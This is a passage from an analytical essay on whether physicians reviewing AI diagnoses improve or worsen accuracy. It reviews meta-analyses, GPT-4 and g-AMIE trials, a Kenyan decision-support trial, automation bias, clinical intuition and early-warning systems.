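Raising the AI's accuracy from 90% to 99% makes the ratio she has to beat eleven times as high.

The physician's own accuracy isn't in the formula, but it matters if she overrides the AI indiscriminately. Suppose she ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. She then corrects 80% of its errors and spoils 20% of its right answers, a ratio of 4, which is too low for an AI that is right 90% of the time. A physician who works this way improves the decisions only if she is more accurate than the AI. A less accurate physician can still help, but only if she knows when to doubt the AI. If a physician approves everything,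 f and h are both zero and her review changes nothing.

### Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

Robert Wachter's prediction requires synergy, which means that the physician and the AI together do better than either would alone. Augmentation is a lower standard, which requires only that the pair do better than the physician alone. If a hospital could let the AI decide by itself, accuracy justifies physician review only when the pair achieves synergy.

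*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means one group averaged 2.3 points lower than the other. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine experiments that used different scales, but the result doesn't show how much a point mattered in each experiment.

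On average, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewing physician does.

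One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with an equally accurate AI. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the people alone 55% and the two together 69%. When people identified birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but the people scored 81% and the pair 90%. To improve on an AI that is 73% accurate, people must correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overturn its right ones. The people judging hotel reviews fell short of that ratio, while those identifying birds easily exceeded it, since the pair could only have reached 90% by correcting at least 63% of the AI's errors.

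Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but a simpler reason also follows from the formula. People more accurate than the AI can beat the ratio without being selective.

The *JAMA* essay relies on this meta-analysis for its claim that physicians worsen AI's performance. The result for tasks where AI outperformed people supports the claim, but many of the participants were students or paid online workers, and most of the AI was not generative. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 preprint by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeats the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than whichever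 performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

The same pattern appeared with newer AI, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but the size of the loss is much less certain. The experiments cover many fields besides medicine, and over 90% of the variation in their results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average predicts little about any one hospital. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that an agent's early mistake would carry through to the results. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because in a small experiment, whichever member of the pair scores higher alone has often been a little lucky. The pair is therefore held to a harder standard than it would be in a large experiment.

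In the preprint, results were also better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task, which supports Pranav Rajpurkar's proposal to divide the work. Dividing the work may not have been the cause, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. In 2024 only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance, too few to show an effect.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conducted a smaller meta-analysis of medicine alone, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently do better than the LLM alone. When clinicians used an LLM for documentation, the documents improved overall, but roughly 26% to 36% of cases contained factual errors. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

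### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 that started much of this debate. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult case vignettes, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

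Physicians earned points for the final diagnosis, but also for listing plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps. An LLM can write full lists for every case, while a physician with several more cases to finish may leave some short, so part of GPT-4's lead may have come from thoroughness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that the trial does not rule out a modest benefit from GPT-4, and that nobody tested why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression.

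Physicians did better on management tasks. In the Stanford study *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians five management vignettes. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time may account for some of the gain. The result is clearly augmentation, but it isn't synergy, because physicians using GPT-4 did only about as well as GPT-4 alone.

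In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) suspected that the physicians in the 2024 trial had used the chatbot badly. They built a version of GPT-4 that wrote its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's and commented on where the two disagreed. Seventy physicians pasted the same vignettes into it, so none of them had to think of a good question. Some saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, while others wrote down their answers first. *npj Digital Medicine* published the trial in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

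In the preprint, physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it answered first. The AI alone averaged 87% or 90% (the preprint gives both figures), which was not significantly better than the physicians who used it. The gain over unaided physicians is much larger than in 2024, which suggests that how physicians use an AI matters, as well as which AI they use. But the score without AI came from the first answers of the physicians who later got a second opinion, so some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again.

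Seeing the AI's opinion first made no significant difference to physicians' total scores in this trial. But physicians who saw it first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. That makes sense if the AI is usually right, because leaning toward its answer would then usually help. Hospitals often worry that physicians who see the AI's answer first will stop thinking for themselves, and leaning toward that answer would hurt patients when the AI is wrong.

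When physicians in the trial revised their answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These counts measure how often the AI improved the physicians' answers, not how often the physicians would have improved the AI's. The AI's second opinions also may not have been independent. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway, which would make it less likely to catch the physician's mistakes.

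### A physician who edits the AI's draft

Google's g-AMIE, a version of the AMIE interviewer, comes closer to the arrangement that medical associations want. It takes the patient's history by text chat but is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or individual advice. It then drafts a clinical note, with a diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A physician reads the chat and both drafts, makes any edits she wants, and decides whether to send the message.

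*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with actors in 60 scenarios. A group of early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules as the AI and wrote their own drafts. Twenty physicians with more than five years' experience reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

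g-AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53% for the early-career physicians. An LLM did this scoring, but human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. The reviewers' edits then improved the diagnoses in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 drafts and made them worse in 13. With the drafts of the early-career physicians, edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of 60.

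The same people did all the reviewing, so the comparison shows how much the value of review depends on the draft. Experienced physicians often improved a colleague's weaker diagnoses, but they made the AI's stronger ones worse more often than better. The formula predicts this when a rises and the reviewer's habits stay the same.

The edits did less damage to the management plans. Reviewers often escalated the plan, for instance by sending the patient for more urgent care. In one published example, g-AMIE's note had not mentioned that the patient might need to go to a hospital. It might therefore be worth having a physician review the plan, even if she should not edit the diagnosis. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts also took physicians about 40% less time than conducting full consultations by text did in an earlier AMIE study.

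Vedadi and colleagues grant that the set-up probably underestimates clinicians. The reviewers could ask for a follow-up consultation but could not question the patient before deciding, and the control groups had to take histories in an unfamiliar way. The reviewers were also new to editing an AI's notes and might get better at it, particularly if someone told them afterward which edits had been mistakes.

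### The Kenyan trial

Only one large randomized trial has tested whether an LLM that checks clinicians' decisions makes primary care patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private company. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

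The roles are the reverse of those in the g-AMIE study. The officer examined the patient and typed notes, and GPT-4o checked the notes in the background. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer could accept the advice, change it or ignore it. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, so each patient's group depended on which officer the patient saw.

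Six family physicians judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. That result was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

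The raw percentages slightly favor care without AI, but the adjusted figure favors care with it. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. An invented example shows how an uneven split can reverse a result.

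| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic compares patients within the same clinic, and adjusting for officer also keeps a few busy officers with unusual results from dominating the result. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still too uncertain to show that the AI helped.

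The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would be an unusually large effect for software. Their best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

When experts rated the notes from 2,000 visits, those from the AI group had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, and similarly higher odds for the treatment plan. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the notes, so a better note doesn't always mean that the officer treated the patient differently. Some direct measures of treatment hardly changed. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients in the AI group and 79% in the group without it, and they were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure with AI.

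Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Even if those include all 232 rejections, the officers followed at least some of the advice in the other 484, so their most common failing was probably to follow only part of a good recommendation.

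The experts judged from the records, without seeing the patients. An officer may have known that a patient couldn't pay for a test or wouldn't go to the hospital. But such reasons would have to be very common to explain most of the 716 cases. The trial suggests that clinicians who can override an AI may lose much of its benefit. It can't show that the AI would have done better alone, because no group received AI-only care and the AI depended on what the officers asked, examined and typed.

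An earlier study at the same company seemed more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues presented this as a quality improvement study, and most of them worked for Penda Health or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The later trial is the stronger test because it assigned the tool at random and used patients' health as its main outcome.

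The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found better records but neither showed that patients were healthier. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was also not significant.

The low rate of treatment failure helps explain this. By the earlier study's estimate, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, or 55 in 1,000. In the later trial, treatment failed for only about 20 patients in 1,000, so most of the errors the tool prevented would not have counted as treatment failures within two weeks. Many people recover from a minor infection whatever the diagnosis, and undiagnosed high blood pressure may do no visible harm for years. A longer trial might therefore show a benefit.

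The studies also differed in how much encouragement clinicians got to use the tool. Korom and colleagues saw larger effects after Penda began encouraging its clinicians to act on the alerts. In the later trial, the officers had no extra incentive to follow the advice.

### Why clinicians accept wrong answers and reject right ones

Automation bias lowers h, because the physician lets the AI's errors through. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms by how suspicious they looked, and showed them a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists'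 accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

More experienced radiologists made somewhat fewer errors on the misleading cases, but even the best group got more than half of them wrong. Hospitals have a person review the AI's output to catch such cases. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the readings had no consequences for patients. But a radiologist with a long list of scans and an AI that is nearly always right has even less reason to be suspicious.

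Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's answer even when it is known to be more accurate, and it raises f. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants could earn money by accurately predicting how well students would do in business school, and had to choose between using their own predictions and a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make predictions, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than they did, and they forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's.

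Physicians who work with an AI every day will see it make mistakes, so by this account they may trust it less than its record deserves. Radiologists also undervalued an AI in an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference summary, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight.

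The average combines two opposite effects. The AI helped when it was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and it did harm when it was unsure. A radiologist who has already made up her mind gains little from a predicted probability of 55%, and may abandon a correct reading because of it. Rajpurkar therefore suggests letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to radiologists, and showing them the AI's prediction only when they are uncertain. An AI like AMIE would be unsuitable for this because its confidence did not track its accuracy.

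Clinicians trust AI both too much and too little. The same physician can accept a wrong answer that looks plausible and reject a right one that surprises her. Both mistakes come from judging an answer by how it looks rather than how likely it is to be right. Telling physicians to trust the AI more, or less, in general would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Legal risk also affects which answers they are willing to override.

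Deskilling works more slowly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish centers that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen but still did some colonoscopies without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients after the centers introduced it than before.

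The study was observational, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have been different after the centers adopted it, or the doctors may have been busier. If the doctors' skill did decline, h would fall while better AI raised the ratio they have to beat.

Deskilling may not be inevitable. In the earlier Kenyan study, the share of visits in the AI group that started out with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as the study went on. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts, though some may have learned only what to type to avoid an alert. The Kenyan tool flagged problems only after the officer had written something, whereas the colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still looking for them. A tool that lets clinicians try first may preserve their skill better, but nobody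 has compared the two designs over several years.

### Where people and AI do better together

The strongest evidence of synergy in diagnosis comes from a study in which no physician or LLM reviewed another's diagnoses. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues used a fixed rule to combine physicians' differential diagnoses with those of five LLMs. The diagnoses covered more than 2,100 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians work through cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single LLMs or groups of LLMs.

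One simple rule of this kind gives one point to the first diagnosis on each list and half a point to the second. Suppose one physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, another lists heart failure and then a clot, and an LLM lists a clot first. The clot wins with two points, although neither physician thought it was the most likely diagnosis. Pooling works because people and LLMs tend to make different mistakes, so their wrong answers are spread over many diagnoses while the right one appears repeatedly.

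No physician in such a group can overrule the AI's correct answer by herself, since she has only one vote. But the study used written cases and LLMs that are now old. If newer LLMs are right in nearly every case where physicians are right, the physicians' votes will add little. Pooling several physicians' opinions also costs more than asking one. And a patient who wants to know why he got a treatment may find that no one person chose it.

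*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a similar rule for one physician and one AI. Clinicians looked for fetuses that lacked the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the two halves of the brain, and rated their confidence. For senior clinicians, the researchers averaged this confidence with the AI's probability to get the final score. The combination was 98.1% accurate, compared with 96.8% for senior clinicians alone and about 97% for the AI alone. The comparison covered only 100 cases, so a lead of about one percentage point is weak evidence, but the method would be easy to test on more.

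The evidence from breast cancer screening is much better because it comes from real patients. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomized more than 100,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

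The trial's 2026 results in *The Lancet* cover interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that screening with AI was no worse, and it did. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) without more false alarms.

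MASAI is the best argument for keeping a person involved, since a radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to call the woman back. But it doesn't show synergy, because no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone. The AI might have done as well without the radiologists, or much worse. The trial does show that radiologists working with AI can cut the number of readings by nearly half and probably miss no more cancers, which is more than most trials with LLMs have shown.

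Unlike the chatbot in Goh's first trial, the software in MASAI decided where a second physician would look. Radiologists gave most of their extra attention to the small share of mammograms most likely to show cancer. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, likewise recommend that teams divide roles and set thresholds for when a person takes over. They drew their framework from other people's research and did not test it, but the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues is consistent with their recommendation.

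Combinations also do well when the person contributes information that the AI lacks. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's drafts worked from the same chat as g-AMIE, so they could disagree with its diagnosis only by reasoning differently about the same facts. A physician who has examined the patient's abdomen has a better reason to override the AI, and her override is more likely to be right. Hospitals could ask reviewers to state what new fact justifies each override. This might reduce overrides based on a first impression, but it would also discourage physicians who correctly suspect a problem and can't explain why.

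A hospital could test whether its physicians improve an AI's decisions by recording the AI's answer, the physician's final answer and the correct answer, as established by someone other than the reviewing physician. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 1,000 cases would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate what share of them the physician corrects. With an AI that is right 99.5% of the time, there would be about five errors, and the hospital would need many thousands of cases to learn whether review was still helping. Yet according to the formula, review is most likely to make decisions worse when the AI is this accurate.

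## What clinical intuition detects that an algorithm misses

If a hospital requires physicians to state a new fact before they override an AI, it will lose some overrides based on intuition, which is fast recognition that comes from experience and that the clinician can't fully explain. For example, a nurse may sense that a baby is ill before she can point to a symptom. How much this loss matters depends on how often such judgments are right and whether the AI could get the same information another way.

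### When an intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years trying to settle when expert intuition can be trusted, and they expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he remained just as certain when he assessed new candidates.

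Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, as the economist Herbert Simon had proposed. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A nurse recognizes a sick baby much as she recognizes that a friend looks tired. This works only if the situation offers cues that are regularly connected with what happens next, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

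Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. The researchers asked them about particular cases in detail and drew out a list of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The lead researcher and a colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and created a training program for new nurses. But interviews about memorable cases are a poor way to count false alarms, so the study is better evidence that the cues exist than that the nurses were usually right.

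Clinicians can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician was known for sensing which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so he had good reason to trust them.

Kahneman and Klein call medicine an environment of "fairly high validity", meaning that useful cues often exist. They add that physicians and nurses are skilled at only some tasks. The table applies their two conditions to five clinical judgments. Only the row about newborns comes from their article.

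| Judgment | Are there reliable early signs? | When does the clinician learn whether she was right? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse suspects infection in a newborn | Yes | Within hours or days |
| An anesthetist adjusts a dose during surgery | Yes | Within minutes |
| A family doctor decides that a feverish child is not seriously ill | Some | Within days, if the family comes back |
| An emergency physician decides not to test for a heart attack | Some | Often never, if the patient goes to another hospital |
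| A psychiatrist predicts whether a patient will attempt suicide | Weak | After months or years, if at all |

A clinician can't tell from how confident she feels whether her intuition is reliable in a given case. Kahneman and Klein found no reliable link between people's confidence and their accuracy, because confidence comes largely from how well the facts fit into a coherent story. A physician's certainty is therefore a weak reason to let her override an AI, and her record on that kind of case would be a much better one.

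### Meehl's broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose comparisons mostly favored formulas over experts, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes nearly every week, but he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't include broken legs, which are too rare to have affected the data behind it, so anyone who knows about the injury should disregard its prediction.

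A physician may notice or learn a decisive fact that a formula omits. A formula that estimates heart risk from age, blood pressure and cholesterol will badly underestimate the risk to a healthy 35-year-old who took cocaine an hour before his chest began to hurt. The smell of smoke on a patient's clothes, or a recent trip to a region with malaria, may also be decisive.

People find too many exceptions to an algorithm's predictions. If an algorithm predicts that a man will go out tonight, everyone agrees that a broken leg will probably keep him at home. A physician who thinks a patient looks too fit to have a blood clot has also noticed something real, but looking fit may have little bearing on whether the patient has a clot.

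Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 900 out of 1,000 patients. Its 100 errors include 10 true broken legs, and the physician spots and corrects all 10. She also thinks she sees a broken leg in 40 other patients, where the fact she noticed makes no difference. The formula is right for roughly 36 of those 40, so reversing its answers spoils 36 and corrects 4. The total number of correct answers falls from 900 to 878. With 10 true broken legs, her overrides do more harm than good if she sees more than about 12 false ones.

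Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest why a physician would see too many exceptions to an algorithm's predictions. True exceptions are rare by definition, so she gets little practice at telling them from false ones. She may also never learn that a patient she treated as an exception was not one.

Meehl's formulas had a fixed list of inputs, but an LLM can use anything that someone types. If someone mentions the cocaine, the LLM can take it into account. The danger is that nobody mentions it, or that the AI doesn't ask. Microsoft's simulated panel solved the hand sanitizer case because it asked the right question, but the answer came from a program that always gave true information.

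Some broken-leg cases affect a whole population at once. A new virus, or a change in how a laboratory reports its results, can make an algorithm wrong about thousands of patients. Watching for such changes is work for a human on the loop. Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment for this reason, though they warn that supervisors tend to become passive.

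### Gut feelings about sick children

The best evidence for intuition in ordinary practice comes from a Belgian study, *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012). It covered 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community pediatrician with an acute illness. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious based on the history and examination and, separately, whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that had not seen these answers later decided which children had been admitted to hospital with a serious infection.

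The feeling matters most when it contradicts the examination. Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not seriously ill, and 6 of them turned out to have a serious infection.

| Children whom the doctor judged not seriously ill | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor felt something was wrong | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor did not | 4 | 3,319 |

The usual measure of such a sign is its likelihood ratio, the share of ill patients who have the sign divided by the share of other patients who have it. Doctors had the feeling about 33.3% of the children with a serious infection and 1.3% of the rest, which gives a ratio of 25.5. Multiplying the odds of illness by this ratio gives the new odds:

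- odds before: 6 ÷ 3,363 = 0.00178, a probability of 0.18%
- odds after: 0.00178 × 25.5 = 0.0455, a probability of 4.3%.

A serious infection was therefore about 24 times as likely when the feeling was present, but even then the child probably didn't have one. Acting on the feeling could have caught two of the six missed cases, with 44 false alarms. By Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, that is worth doing if the benefit of catching a serious infection is more than 22 times the harm of a false alarm. A second examination or a phone call the next day easily meets this condition, but a week in hospital on intravenous antibiotics might not.

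A doctor who acts on the feeling in this way is only looking again, not overriding a diagnosis. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that she examine the child fully, seek advice from someone more experienced and tell the parents what to watch for. If physicians ordered another test when their intuition made them doubt an AI's answer, they could be wrong 22 times out of 23 and still help their patients.

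The result depends on six children. Doctors felt uneasy about two of them, and if they had felt uneasy about only one, the ratio would have been half as large. The published range for the ratio is 7.9 to 82.0, which corresponds to a probability of illness between 1.4% and about 13%. Even at the low end, the feeling would be a useful warning.

Later studies are less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, 518 clinicians in England assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Those who felt something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for the children's other characteristics, the feeling did not predict which children would come back sicker. If clinicians were reacting to signs they had also recorded, such as pallor or fast breathing, the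 adjustment may have removed what made the feeling useful. The antibiotics may also have prevented some children from getting worse. The study still gives little support to the idea that clinicians sense something beyond the signs they can record.

*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study in an emergency department, found nearly the reverse of the Belgian pattern. A clinician's sense of reassurance helped to rule out serious bacterial infections, but a sense of alarm did not significantly predict them. The study included only 162 children, 46 of whom had such an infection, so the group was far sicker than the children in Belgium. Like any test, a clinician's gut feeling may work well in one setting but not in another.

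In the Belgian data, more experienced doctors had the feeling less often, and theirs was no more accurate than that of junior doctors, which is puzzling if intuition comes from experience. Van den Bruel and colleagues think that senior doctors had come to include the relevant signs in their ordinary assessment. Lack of feedback could be another reason, since only 21 of the 3,890 children had a serious infection and a family doctor may see very few such cases in a year.

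Much of the experience behind the doctors' gut feelings may have been the parents'. A parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones was one of the strongest common triggers, multiplying the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. A mother who has nursed her son through ten fevers knows what they are normally like, and the doctor picks up her alarm. An AI could ask her whether this fever is different, but it might not notice that she is close to tears as she answers.

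### How physicians miss heart attacks

Heart attacks are a harder test of physicians' judgment, because a physician who sends a patient home may never learn what happened to him. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, built a model that predicts a patient's chance of a heart attack and compared its predictions with physicians' decisions about whom to test. They concluded that physicians tested patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, while failing to test others who were predictably at high risk.

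Showing that physicians tested too many low-risk patients is fairly simple, because those patients have test results. It is harder to show that they tested too few high-risk patients, because nobody knows what the missing tests would have found, and the physician might have had a good reason to skip them. For example, the model might rate a man as high-risk, but he tells his physician that the pain began when he lifted a sofa, and she can reproduce it by pressing on his ribs. If physicians usually have reasons like this, their untested high-risk patients should mostly turn out fine.

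Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the patients afterward. Patients whom the model rated as high-risk but physicians did not test went on to have serious health problems, and some died. This makes it unlikely that the physicians' judgments were generally more accurate than the model's predictions, but it does not prove that testing would have helped, because some of the patients may have been too frail to treat.

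To deal with this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts whose physicians order more tests with shifts whose physicians order fewer. Patients rarely know which kind of shift they are arriving on, so the patients on each should be similar. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 high-risk patients arrive on shifts that test 40% of them, and 1,000 similar patients arrive on shifts that test 20%. If 30 of the first group die and 40 of the second, the extra 200 tests probably saved about 10 lives, and the physicians who tested less were missing patients who needed testing. If equal numbers die, the physicians who tested less were choosing well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that the actual differences between shifts confirmed both kinds of error. The comparison would be misleading if shifts that tested more also gave better care in other ways, for instance because they had more nurses.

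Payment for each test or fear of lawsuits could explain why physicians test too much, but neither easily explains why the same physicians also test too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute the errors to judgment. They found suggestive evidence that physicians use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. Chest pain is not a broken-leg case, because physicians see it constantly and it appears in the records.

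The study is strong evidence against letting a physician's impression decide who gets tested, but her impressions may still contain useful information. A model can be better on average even if she is right about the man with the sofa. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer proposes cutting tests for predictably low-risk patients and giving some of them to untested high-risk patients. A hospital could do this and still let a physician order a test when she feels uneasy, since an unnecessary test is usually a smaller mistake than a missed heart attack. The hospital would have more reason to question her when she wants to cancel a test that the model recommends.

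### Nurses' worry as data

A hospital can also feed clinicians' intuitions into an algorithm. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe such a rule for children in primary care. It excludes serious infection only if the clinician has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no breathing difficulty, no temperature above 39.5°C and, between the ages of 1 and 2½, no diarrhea. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%, compared with 62% and 97% for gut feeling alone in the Belgian study. Among 10,000 children like those in Belgium, about 54 would have a serious infection. The rule would flag about 52 of them and gut feeling about 33, but the rule would also raise nearly 1,300 false alarms, compared with about 275 for gut feeling.

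CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients, infers nurses' worry from what they do. Nurses notice small changes, such as a patient who grows paler as he needs slightly more oxygen, or whose blood pressure takes longer to recover after they turn him in bed. They then check him more often than hospital policy requires and write more comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, an earlier paper about the system, notes that other staff rarely look at these comments. CONCERN uses the timing and frequency of the recorded checks and comments to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon that the patient's nurses and physicians can see.

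Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested CONCERN in four hospitals in the northeastern United States and reported the results in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the CONCERN icon and 37 to continue as usual, for a year at each site, and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for about every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (plausible range 22% to 47%). Average stays were also about half a day shorter.

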